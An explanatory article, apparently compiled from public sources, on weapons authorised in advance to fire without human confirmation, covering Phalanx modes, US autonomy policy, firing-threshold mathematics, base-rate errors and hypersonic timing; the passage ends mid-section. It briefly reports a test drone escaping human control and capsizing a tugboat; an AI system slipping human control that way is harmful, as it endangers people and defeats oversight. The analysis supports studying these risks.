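# Military systems authorised in advance to fire without human confirmation

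## What it means to authorise a shot in advance

Some military weapon systems can fire without a person approving the particular shot. People decide beforehand what kind of object the weapon may attack and under what conditions, then switch it on. Sensors and a computer check each approaching object against these criteria, and the weapon fires when an object meets them. The military term for using a weapon against a particular target is an engagement, and one authorised in advance, with no human confirming the shot, is a pre-authorised engagement. The usual argument for allowing this is that an attack can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. People disagree about how often that is true, who controls such a system once it is running, and who should be held responsible when it hits the wrong thing.

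The crew of a US warship can authorise Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun carried as a last defence, to fire in advance just by choosing a mode. Its two main modes are manual, in which the computer picks out a threat and recommends firing but an operator fires the gun, and automatic, in which the gun fires at the threat without a further order. Suppose a crew switches the gun to automatic because hostile missiles could reach the area. Hours later, the radar detects a missile closing fast on the ship. It meets the conditions for firing, and the gun destroys it a mile out. The crew had approved the automatic setting hours before, without anyone on board approving that particular missile as a target.

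Something close to this happened in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. According to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, Houthi forces in Yemen fired one anti-ship cruise missile at about 11:30 that night, and the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down without injury or damage. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times that Phalanx, the ship's close-in gun, destroyed the missile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, estimated from a speed of about 300 metres a second that the missile may have been five seconds from the hull. If the gun was in automatic, the shot needed no human decision after someone turned the switch. The five seconds are the time left before impact, though, not the time the crew had to think. Destroyers carry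 weapons with much longer range, and the official would not say why the close-in gun was needed.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement follows the same steps whether people or computers carry them out. A sensor detects an object, and the system then keeps a track of it, which is a running record of its position, speed, course and presumed identity. People or computers identify the object as a threat or as harmless, decide whether to fire, fire the weapon, and assess whether the target needs another shot. Navies usually spread these jobs over several separate systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists them all, from search to cease-fire, as functions of one gun. Because Phalanx assesses its own kills, it can repeat the whole sequence without a new order.

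Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human's place by picturing these steps as a loop.

| Position of the human | Last human act that the shot depends on | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approving the target, at the decision step | No shot |
| On the loop | Switching the system on; after that the operator can only stop it | The system fires |
| Out of the loop | Switching the system on, or launching it | The system fires, and no one can stop it |

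Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode. In automatic mode, with a sailor at the panel, it has a human on the loop, because the operator can use a manual override to break off an attack, as the training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* explains. The operator can do this only during the veto window, the time between the system announcing an engagement and the last moment a human can stop it. A sailor who needs longer than that to understand and react is nominally on the loop but cannot stop the engagement. The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example of a system with a human out of the loop. It has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

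### The US definitions

Official US policy does not use the loop at all. CSIS, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing a requirement for one that does not exist; he used to direct the Pentagon office in charge of the policy. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also gone by the name Department of War.)

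The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) noted the missing word, but the deletion changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

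An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This does not always require that operators be able to prevent the first shot, because the damage may not become unacceptable until well after it is fired.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The system may still find, track and identify targets, rank them, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to them, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A homing missile that locks on after launch also qualifies if crews use it in a way that makes its seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose.

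Whether US policy classes a weapon with advance authorisation to fire as autonomous depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class, such as all tanks of one model, does not qualify. A crew that lets a Phalanx gun fire automatically at any fast object closing on the ship has approved a general class, so the Phalanx in that mode counts as an autonomous weapon system. It is an operator-supervised one, because the operator can override it. The category therefore includes designs that are decades old, since the Navy ran operational tests of the Phalanx aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977.

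The boundary of the category is still unclear. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after one formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks in the area, on the theory that each belonged to the formation the commander picked. The wording may also change soon, because President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, as DefenseScoop reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

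### A decision that comes earlier and covers more

An operator who confirms a shot approves firing at one object at that moment. A crew that sets its ship's gun to automatic gives permission before a target has appeared, and that permission covers a class of targets in an area around the ship until someone switches the gun back. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a system to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get new instructions from the operator.

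A captain who authorises a shot in advance can set the conditions calmly and with advice, while a sailor who must confirm a shot at an incoming missile may have only seconds. But the captain must decide without having seen the target.

An incident in the Gulf War on 25 February 1991 illustrates the danger of authorising fire in advance. The War Zone describes it in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The crew of the British destroyer HMS *Exeter* saw smoke ashore, where Iraqi troops had dynamited an oil well, and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that lure missiles away from a ship. The crew of a nearby American ship, USS *Jarrett*, had already set its Phalanx gun to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired,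 and some of the rounds hit *Missouri*. *Exeter*'s crew made the first mistake, but it led only to a warning and a cloud of chaff. The gun then made a wrong engagement, meaning it fired at something nobody should have fired at, because the chaff fell within the class of objects that *Jarrett*'s crew had cleared it to shoot.

*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Glenn Brindel, who commanded the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in 1987, normally kept his Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. After two missiles struck the ship, he said he had not been able to switch the gun to automatic in time. His caution seems to have led to a missed engagement, which means firing too late at a real attacker or not at all. However, manual mode may not be to blame. *Navy Investigators Focusing on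 Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, also in the Los Angeles Times, cites sources who said that even in manual the radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire.

Armed forces have always given permission to fire in advance through rules of engagement, the standing orders that state when they may use their weapons. A sentry ordered to fire at anything hostile has this kind of permission, but he still has to look at what is coming and judge whether it is hostile. He can hold his fire because the driver is waving a white shirt, even though his orders never mentioned that, and he can explain himself afterwards. A gun in automatic mode uses measurements such as speed, height and course as stand-ins for hostility, and anything its sensors do not measure has no effect on whether it fires. Authorising a machine in advance therefore keeps the human judgement made in the order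 but removes the one made at the moment of firing.

US policy requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the rules of engagement. For a gun in automatic mode, they have to turn those rules into measurable conditions before the first target appears, and they have to anticipate false targets such as chaff. This is so even though the second judgement is not always reliable. Sentries panic, while the gun applies the same test every time, and experiments can provide some evidence about the quality of each.

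### Software that only recommends

Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns programs that sift surveillance data and propose targets for a person to approve or reject. The US definitions group these programs with semi-autonomous systems when they are part of a weapon, because an operator still selects the target. A separate concern is that the person may approve targets without checking them properly, but no shot is fired without that approval.

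A single setting can separate a system that recommends shots from one authorised in advance to fire them. Phalanx, for example, only recommends shots in manual mode but fires without confirmation in automatic. A newer weapon, the Altius drone, can fly a whole mission by itself, and its American maker, Anduril, markets it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target. If so, armed forces are using the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of policy could make it an autonomous one without any change to the drone itself. An inspector could not tell from the hardware whether a human confirms the shots.

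### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

None of this requires machine learning. Phalanx went into production in 1978, and weapons of that generation apply tests written by programmers, such as whether an object is closing, how fast, and from what direction. Given the measurements, an engineer can work out whether the gun will fire. A crew still cannot fully predict what it will fire at, because no one can list everything at sea that might produce those measurements. After an incident like the one with *Jarrett*, though, engineers can look for the test that the chaff passed and change it.

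Engineers build a learned classifier by showing a program many labelled examples, such as radar or camera images of missiles and other objects, and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program then gives each new object a score, but it contains no written rule for the score that a person could read. Engineers have to test the classifier to find out how it behaves, and the error rate they measure holds only for objects like those in the test. If an enemy changes the look of its missiles, or the season changes the background, that error rate can become inaccurate without anyone noticing. Retraining the classifier to correct one mistake may change other answers too, so engineers have to test it again from the start.

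The U.S. Department of Defense requires tests of systems with AI to show that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new data. Before a new autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also check that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data inputs. It is less clear how far practice follows these rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six officials had identified risks in operational use and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The uncertainty about monitoring matters more than the identified risks,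 which a careful team ought to find, because monitoring is how people would learn that a classifier's error rate has drifted. The sample is tiny, some of the projects are at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons.

The two methods can also work together. A classifier may supply the score, while a fixed rule written by people sets the minimum score and the area for firing.

### What the evidence can answer

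Each kind of evidence on pre-authorised engagement is good for some questions and poor for others. Calculation can partly settle whether a human has time to confirm a shot, using the missile's speed, the range at which radar detects it and the time the interceptor needs. It can also show how many wrong shots to expect from a given rule, but the results depend on inputs, many of which militaries keep secret. Weapons in service show what is technically possible and what governments have been willing to allow, but much of what the public knows about them comes from manufacturers, who, as Just Security remarks, choose whatever terms win contracts.

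Accident investigations are the best source on how things go wrong with real crews, since they can follow one failure second by second. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody investigates the thousands of uneventful hours a gun spends in automatic mode. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by testing whether people catch a machine's mistakes less often when it has usually been right, but the participants are in no danger and often are not sailors. Wargames and models of escalation are useful for finding paths by which two automated forces might draw each other into a fight neither government ordered, but they are nearly useless for estimating how likely any given path is.

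Deciding who should answer for a wrong engagement requires legal and moral analysis, however much test data there is. Official rules show what a state permits its forces to do, but it is harder to learn what those forces actually do. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through its reviews.

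## How a firing threshold works and how its errors can be estimated

A weapon that fires without human confirmation uses a firing threshold, which is the set of measured conditions, or the score, at which the system may fire. Someone must define the threshold in measurable terms because a computer can't apply any other kind of test. Engineers have published a good deal about such tests under the name "threat evaluation and weapon assignment", which means ranking approaching aircraft and missiles and matching weapons to them. These publications describe the general design, but the settings of real weapons are not public. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review written with South African air defence in mind, notes that the inner workings of such systems are usually secret.

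### From radar echo to permission to fire

A radar or another sensor first detects the object. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) gives typical figures for radar. A short-range surveillance radar updates at least once a second and measures an object's range to within 5 to 20 metres, while a long-range one updates every ten seconds and can be 100 to 500 metres off. Software joins successive detections into a track and merges reports of the same object from different sensors. It then uses the object's position, height, speed and course to calculate how far the object is from whatever the crew is defending and how soon it could arrive. Ground reflections, echoes from other objects and jamming can corrupt these numbers, and the errors carry through to every later step.

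The next step is identification, which can partly follow simple rules. In a conventional war, for example, an aircraft that gives the wrong answer to an electronic identification challenge may count as unknown or hostile. In the ground-based design that Roux and van Vuuren describe, an operator who manages the air picture can correct the labels, and typically only unknown and hostile tracks go forward. A correctly identified airliner therefore goes no further, but one with a faulty transponder, the device that answers the challenge, may stay unknown and go forward.

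Threat evaluation then gives each remaining track a score based on capability and intent. Capability, or whether the object could do damage, is fairly easy to assess. No sensor measures intent, so the software infers it from behaviour. The 2008 design by Roux and van Vuuren includes measures of how soon an aircraft could reach a defended site and how directly it is flying there, on a scale from 0 (away from the site) to 1 (straight towards it). An airliner descending to a runway beside an air base would score close to 1 for directness. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) combines range, speed, height, type and intent, and ranks a very close cargo plane that intends to attack as a greater threat than a distant fighter. But the method takes intent as an input, so someone must already have judged it.

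US Navy crews assess air threats in a similar way. Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, identified 18 cues that experienced air-defence personnel use, of which a person typically checked 6 to 13. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its answer to the identification challenge, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a known air route and radar emissions. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, lists 22 factors, each with a range of values for friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher's algorithm starts with a baseline threat rating for the presumed type of aircraft and adjusts it on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8.

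The algorithm's ratings correlated at .708 with those of 17 experienced participants. That is decent agreement, but the reported significance level is consistent with a comparison of only about ten tracks, and agreement with officers does not show that the algorithm correctly identifies who is hostile. The officers preferred ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" to a number, which suggested a precision that the judgement did not have. Much of this research was never meant to trigger a weapon. DST's *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, describes an aid for crews to consider alongside their own ranking. A gun in automatic mode needs an exact cut-off, and it fires without anyone there to treat the rating as a rough guide.

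Once a track passes the threshold, the system has to assign a weapon to it. There is little to decide with one gun, but with many launchers and many attackers this becomes an optimisation problem. Exact solutions take too long at realistic sizes, so working systems use approximations. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) sets up the problem with each target's threat level as a weight. An inflated score for a harmless track can therefore both get the track shot at and use up an interceptor needed against a real attacker.

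The next step depends on the level of automation. Roux and van Vuuren use a scale from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in which the "consensual" level puts a human in the loop and the "monitored" level puts one on the loop. South African doctrine at the time required an operator to send each engagement order by hand. Roux and van Vuuren found that navies often ran the system fully automatically on warships, where it mainly protects the ship itself against missiles and other weapons launched from a distance.

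At the monitored level, waiting for a better score leaves a person less time to veto the shot. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a classifier for combat aircraft that gives a new answer after each second of flight data, with confidence that rises as the data accumulate. The computing takes about a hundredth of a second. Nearly all the delay comes from watching the target, which a faster processor would not shorten.

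### What each mistake costs

How high should the threshold be? Suppose that the software has produced p, the probability that a track is hostile, and that this is the last moment at which a shot would help. Firing does harm if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of a wrong engagement. Holding fire does harm if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed engagement. Firing is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_wrong is smaller than p × C_miss. Rearranged, the rule is to fire if

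$$p > \frac{C_{wrong}}{C_{wrong} + C_{miss}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong engagement is relative to a missed one. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. If a missed engagement is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and a crew following the rule would fire at some tracks that are probably harmless.

The formula does not include the chance that the shot hits. If the weapon is as likely to hit an airliner as a missile, the threshold stays the same, because the chance of a hit cancels from both sides. But an airliner in level flight is easier to hit, which raises the threshold. If the weapon would always hit the airliner and would hit the missile half the time, a threshold of 50% rises to 67%.

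The formula also assumes that there is no later chance to fire. Suppose a ship's gun could still stop four in five of the missiles that the ship's long-range interceptors don't engage. The expected loss from wrongly holding back an interceptor is then only a fifth of C_miss. If the two errors were originally weighted equally, the threshold for launching the interceptor rises from 50% to 83%. No other weapon can fire after a last-ditch gun, which is one reason to let it fire on weaker evidence than a long-range interceptor.

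Measurement cannot determine how bad a wrong engagement is compared with a missed one. If a frigate has 200 sailors and an airliner has 300 people on board, a navy that counted only lives, and counted them equally, would set the threshold at 300 / (300 + 200), or 60%. If it gave each sailor three times the weight of a passenger, the threshold would be 33%. It might also consider the risk that shooting down the airliner or losing the frigate would start a war. These are moral and political choices, and any threshold implies them, even if nobody has discussed them. An engineer who picks 80% because it did well in trials has in effect decided that a wrong engagement is four times as bad as a missed one.

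Other parts of the software involve similar choices. In the 2008 design by Roux and van Vuuren, commanders give each defended site a priority before deployment, and the priorities add up to 1. To get an aircraft's total threat value, the software multiplies its threat to each site by that site's priority and adds the results. If a power station has a priority of 0.6 and a bridge 0.1, an aircraft that threatens only the bridge gets a sixth of the total value of one that poses the same threat only to the power station.

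The rule also works only if p is a probability, and many threat scores are not. A directness score of 0.9 means that an aircraft is flying almost straight at a site, not that nine in ten such aircraft attack. The most elaborate part of the 2008 design does estimate the chance of an attack, but this requires knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics, and Roux and van Vuuren say that data on how an enemy flies and fights is nearly impossible to get.

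### The same alarm in war and in a crisis

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when hostile tracks are rare. For example, a classifier might flag 99% of hostile tracks and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 tracks are hostile, it flags 99 of them and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the 1,098 flagged tracks are hostile. If half of the 100,000 tracks are hostile, it flags 49,500 hostile and 500 harmless ones, so 99% of the flagged tracks are hostile.

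The calculation is simpler using odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 99, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The odds before the flag depend only on the base rate, the share of tracks in the area that are hostile.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Probability that a flagged track is hostile | Harmless tracks flagged for each hostile one |
|---|---|---|
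| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 |

In open war, airlines stay away and a large share of the tracks near a warship may be hostile. In a crisis, airliners still fly past armed ships whose crews expect an attack that will probably not come. A navy that weighs the two mistakes equally could let the gun fire at any track more than 50% likely to be hostile. A track flagged by this classifier is 99% likely to be hostile in the war but only 9% likely in the crisis, when firing on every flag would mean firing at about ten harmless tracks for every hostile one. A classifier threshold that is safe in open war can therefore be unsafe in a crisis.

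Software can take the base rate into account, but people have to supply that rate, and they get it from intelligence. Intelligence reports ranked third among the cues in Liebhaber and Feher's study. A mistaken warning of an attack makes every track in the area look more dangerous, including airliners. Liebhaber and Feher also repeat an older recommendation, from interviews with air-defence officers, that displays should use base rates to show how typical an event is. A person who sees that 999 in 1,000 such tracks are harmless at least has a reason to hesitate, while a fixed cut-off stays the same.

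Raising the threshold for a crisis also lets more attackers through. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulated a defence against groups of drones. With degraded sensors and a conservative detection rule, the defenders kept out every attacker in only 27% of runs. Because those runs combined both conditions, the figure does not show how much the conservative rule alone contributed to the failures.

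The example counts one decision per track, but a radar that updates every second gives the classifier a new chance to be wrong every second. If each look had an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, a harmless aircraft watched for 100 seconds would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Real errors tend to persist from one look to the next, so the true figure would be lower. Designers can also require several matching answers in a row. When Bhutia and colleagues tried such a test, their classifier named the type of aircraft correctly in 88% of one-second samples, but only 85% of flights had more than ten correct answers in succession. Readers therefore need to know whether an accuracy figure applies to a look, a track or an hour of operation before they can interpret it.

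### What testing can establish

If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, the false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000 for 90% of flagged tracks to be hostile. Testers can calculate how many trials they would need to demonstrate that rate.

Suppose testers run n independent trials on harmless tracks and see no wrong engagements. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives a q of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without an error, testers can therefore claim, at the 95% level, an error rate below 1%. To claim fewer than 1 wrong engagement in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

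Engineers can run many trials without firing a weapon by replaying recorded civil flights through the software and counting how often it would have fired. Missed engagements are harder to test because each trial needs a realistic attacker, and recordings of an enemy's newest missile are scarce.

Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a ship that tracks 1,000 harmless objects a day with its gun in automatic mode would fire at one of them every ten days on average.

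This calculation assumes that the recordings are independent. If the 30,000 recordings come from 30 air routes flown 1,000 times each, the test may be worth little more than 30 trials, and the upper bound is then nearer 10% than 1 in 10,000. The result also holds only for the conditions of the test. When Bhutia and colleagues added random noise to their test data, the accuracy for intent fell from 93% to 83% at a medium setting and to 75% at the highest. They regard only the lower noise levels as realistic, but a crew cannot control the noise it faces in bad weather or under jamming.

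Their headline figures need care for other reasons too. They generated the flights by computer, 500 for each of eight aircraft types, so five-eighths of the traffic was military. Bombers and airliners were hard to tell apart, and the program could answer "bomber or airliner", which was scored as correct for either. That answer is useful to a pilot, who can go and look, but not to a gun. The figure for intent is weaker still, because the researchers defined a hostile aircraft as, roughly, a military type that points at the defender and closes in. Their 93% therefore measures how well the program reproduces that rule, not how well it detects a real pilot's intent.

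An error rate estimated from past tracks does not carry over to battle if the enemy uses deception. Harmless traffic does not try to fool the sensors, but an enemy can study what a system responds to and try to make an attacker look harmless or something harmless look like an attacker. A random sample of past tracks contains few such cases or none, so a run without errors, however long, sets no upper limit on how often an enemy could succeed. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model deceptive behaviour.

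The same error can also recur across a fleet. If one Patriot battery's software misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, as happened in Iraq in 2003, every battery with the same software may do so in the same situation. Fifty ships running one program therefore do not provide fifty independent tests of it, and a second ship in the area does not provide an independent check on the first. The average number of wrong engagements may be no higher than with fifty different programs, but they would tend to happen at around the same time, perhaps on the first day of a crisis when all fifty crews switch to automatic. An average taken from peacetime trials would not reveal this clustering.

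### Limits attached to the permission

Because no realistic test can rule out errors, commanders can also limit the permission to fire, including with the time and area limits that the US directive requires.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | The kind of object the weapon aims at | Lookalikes, and people near the target |
| Area | Where the weapon may attack | Who enters the area, and where a faulty weapon comes down |
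| Duration | How long the situation can drift from what the commander assumed | Anything that changes before the time runs out |
| Number of shots | The number of engagements before someone has to renew the permission | Whether those shots are right, and what happens when they run out |
| Abort | Engagements after a person has stepped in | Everything before that, and a broken link |
| Logging | Nothing during the engagement | Whether anyone reads the record and acts on it |

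A Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 shows that specifying a target type and a destination does not guarantee what a weapon will hit. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, which relays a New York Times investigation, operators programmed a drone to fly towards a petrol station and left the software to pick the exact object, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby, killing three civilians. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drone had miscalculated its flight path and that the three were running for shelter. On these accounts, the classifier may have made no mistake. Even thirty thousand error-free trials of its ability to recognise propane tanks would not have tested for the flight-path error that led to the deaths.

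Limiting a weapon to an area does not control who is inside it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones chose their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that after a launch "everything will be dead" in the selected area. The firing threshold for such a weapon consists almost entirely of the area limit, so the commander has to be right about everyone inside. According to Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that civilians can enter the area after the launch and that soldiers can surrender or be wounded, which protects them from attack.

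The risk of a wrong engagement falls roughly in proportion to the time for which automatic fire is permitted. The ship with 1,000 harmless tracks a day and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1 in 10 chance of a wrong engagement in a day of automatic fire, and about 1 in 240 in an hour. A cap on the number of engagements is cruder, but it is the only one of these limits that holds however bad the classifier is. A gun permitted two engagements cannot make three wrong ones, although fifty ships with two each could still make a hundred. The cap weakens the defence most in a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defender can handle one by one.

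An abort command works only if someone notices the problem in time and the weapon receives the order. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece against such weapons, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. A gun that stops missiles seconds from the hull finishes its whole engagement in far less time than that. Logging cannot prevent a wrong engagement as it happens, but to find its cause and learn the true error rate in service, engineers need a record of what the sensors measured and which condition the track met.

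Some of these limits change the base rate as well as capping the damage. If a commander allows automatic fire only in a sector closed to civil aircraft, and only at objects faster than any airliner, hardly any harmless track can qualify. That can help more than a better classifier. It supports a monograph from US Army War College Press (2026), which urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, including when, where and how commanders use these weapons, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, similarly wanted treaty talks to focus less on human control as such and more on reducing inadvertent engagements through a safety net of several practices. Deptula, in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, goes further and expects that with suitable control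 measures such weapons will make the use of force more ethical. That is plausible for a closed sector of sky, but less so for a petrol station in a city, where the available limits did not keep the explosion away from civilians.

### Open sky, open sea and ground combat

Whether a permission to fire can be safe depends heavily on where it applies. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) distinguishes settings by clutter, meaning how much else is present that could confuse a sensor. He accepts that weapons without human authorisation may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but argues that they cannot replace a person in close combat on the ground. There, a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or about to shoot, and a child by the road may be playing or planting a bomb.

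The base-rate result supports only part of this. Clutter raises the false-alarm rate by making each harmless object more likely to look hostile. The ratio of harmless to hostile objects is a separate quantity. The sky over a busy strait in a crisis may be uncluttered in Ramos's sense, because every aircraft shows clearly on radar, but still contain a thousand harmless aircraft for each attacker. In that case, ten of every eleven aircraft that the 99% classifier flags would be harmless.

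Depending on the target, a clean background could make up for this by pushing the false-alarm rate down to 1 in 9,000 or better. In the simulation by Bhutia and colleagues, the program recognised over 95% of missiles from the first second of flight and continued to identify them correctly. It had far more trouble with bombers and airliners. Part of that may be an artefact, since they gave both the same speeds, 75 to 105 metres a second, well below an airliner's cruising speed. Still, almost no civilian aircraft flies like a fast missile, while a large military aircraft can fly much like an airliner. Ramos's exception for air and sea is therefore strongest for guns that fire only at incoming missiles, and a clean background is not enough for weapons that may fire at manned aircraft during a crisis.

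On the ground, the base rate of enemy targets can be high. Along a front line from which all civilians have fled, most of the people in view may be enemy soldiers, so even a mediocre classifier would usually be right when it labelled someone as one. But soldiers, unlike missiles, can surrender, and the correct decision then changes even though the sensor detects the same uniform in the same trench. This problem supports Ramos's conclusion better than clutter does, and more sensors would not remove it.

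Ramos's own experience makes leaving the decision to a person look less safe than he would like. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised fire at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Agreement among three sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and his men shared the same fear and expectation. Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He wants it to advise while a person decides, and experiments can test how well people check such advice.

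Distinction is the legal rule that armed forces must tell military targets from civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out critics' objection that some autonomous weapons are technically incapable of satisfying this rule, however carefully commanders use them. That seems too strong for the errors in this example, because the base rate changes how often the same classifier is right, from 9% of the time in one setting to 99% in another. The objection still applies where no setting makes the weapon reliable, such as when a soldier may surrender at any moment.

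Commanders may also move a system out of the setting that made it safe. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper written for Congress, argues that the most urgent problem is the spread of modern AI to a wider range of uses than earlier, more bounded autonomous systems had. As the base-rate example illustrates, a ship that leaves the open ocean for a strait full of light aircraft and ferries needs a new threshold or a narrower permission, even if its gun and software are the same.

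## How much time a hypersonic missile leaves for a human decision

People who argue that an attack can leave no time for human confirmation often point to hypersonic missiles, which fly faster than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) and manoeuvre within the atmosphere. Chierici writes in *Intent at Hypersonic Velocity* that such a missile can strike so quickly that human decision-makers have "virtually no window" to verify the threat. Proponents of this argument reason that the attacker chooses when and from where to fire, and the defender's radar may detect the missile only shortly before it arrives. The defender then needs time to form a track, compute where to aim and fly an interceptor out to the target. If the time left over is shorter than a person needs to understand the situation, a navy that insists on confirmation has in effect chosen to lose the ship. They add that confirmation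 would provide little benefit, because no airliner flies at Mach 5 and the person would nearly always have approved the shot.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, made a related case in August 2025. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he said that future defences against drones and missiles must be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy targets without involving a human. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. The part about not involving a human is the reporter's paraphrase, and Gainey's quoted words describe a system that identifies a threat and automatically selects the right weapon, a choice that a person could still approve. His main reason was the number of threats rather than their speed, since he expects swarms of drones, which are slow, to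 overwhelm current defences soon. He put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy alone.

### How far away a ship can detect a missile

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The greatest distance at which it has a line of sight to the missile is

$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius of about 8,500 km, a third more than the Earth's real radius, and this gives 4.12√h. The antenna and the missile each have their own distance to the horizon, and the formula adds the two.

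A missile flying 10 metres above the sea comes into view of a ship's radar at about 31 km if the antenna is 20 metres above the water. It then reaches the ship in about 115 seconds at 0.27 km/s, 35 seconds at 0.9 km/s and 18 seconds at 1.7 km/s.

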